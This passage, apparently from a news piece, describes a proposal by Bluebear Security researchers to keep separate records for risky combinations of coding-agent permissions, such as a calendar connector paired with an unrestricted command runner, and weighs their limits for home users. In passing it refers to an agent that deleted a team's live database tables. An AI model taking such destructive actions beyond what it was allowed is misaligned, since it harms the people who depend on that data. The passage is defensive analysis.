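Salomon and colleagues propose keeping a separate kind of record for dangerous combinations and reserving CVE for defects and bypassed controls in particular products. A company would note which agents are affected, what they can do, which control is missing and who must deal with it. The record would stay open until someone reduced the agents' access, added a control or formally accepted the risk. For the team with the deleted tables, the remedy would be read-only access to live databases by default, with separate approval for deletions.

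The three work for Bluebear Security, which sells security technology for coding agents, and they have not yet tested whether such records reduce harm. The records suit a company with a security team, which could list a calendar connector and an unrestricted command runner as one problem and assign someone to fix it. They do little for a person who installed both at home with one click, because that person depends on the maker to publish a warning and choose a safe default. Another company's private record puts no pressure on the maker to do either.
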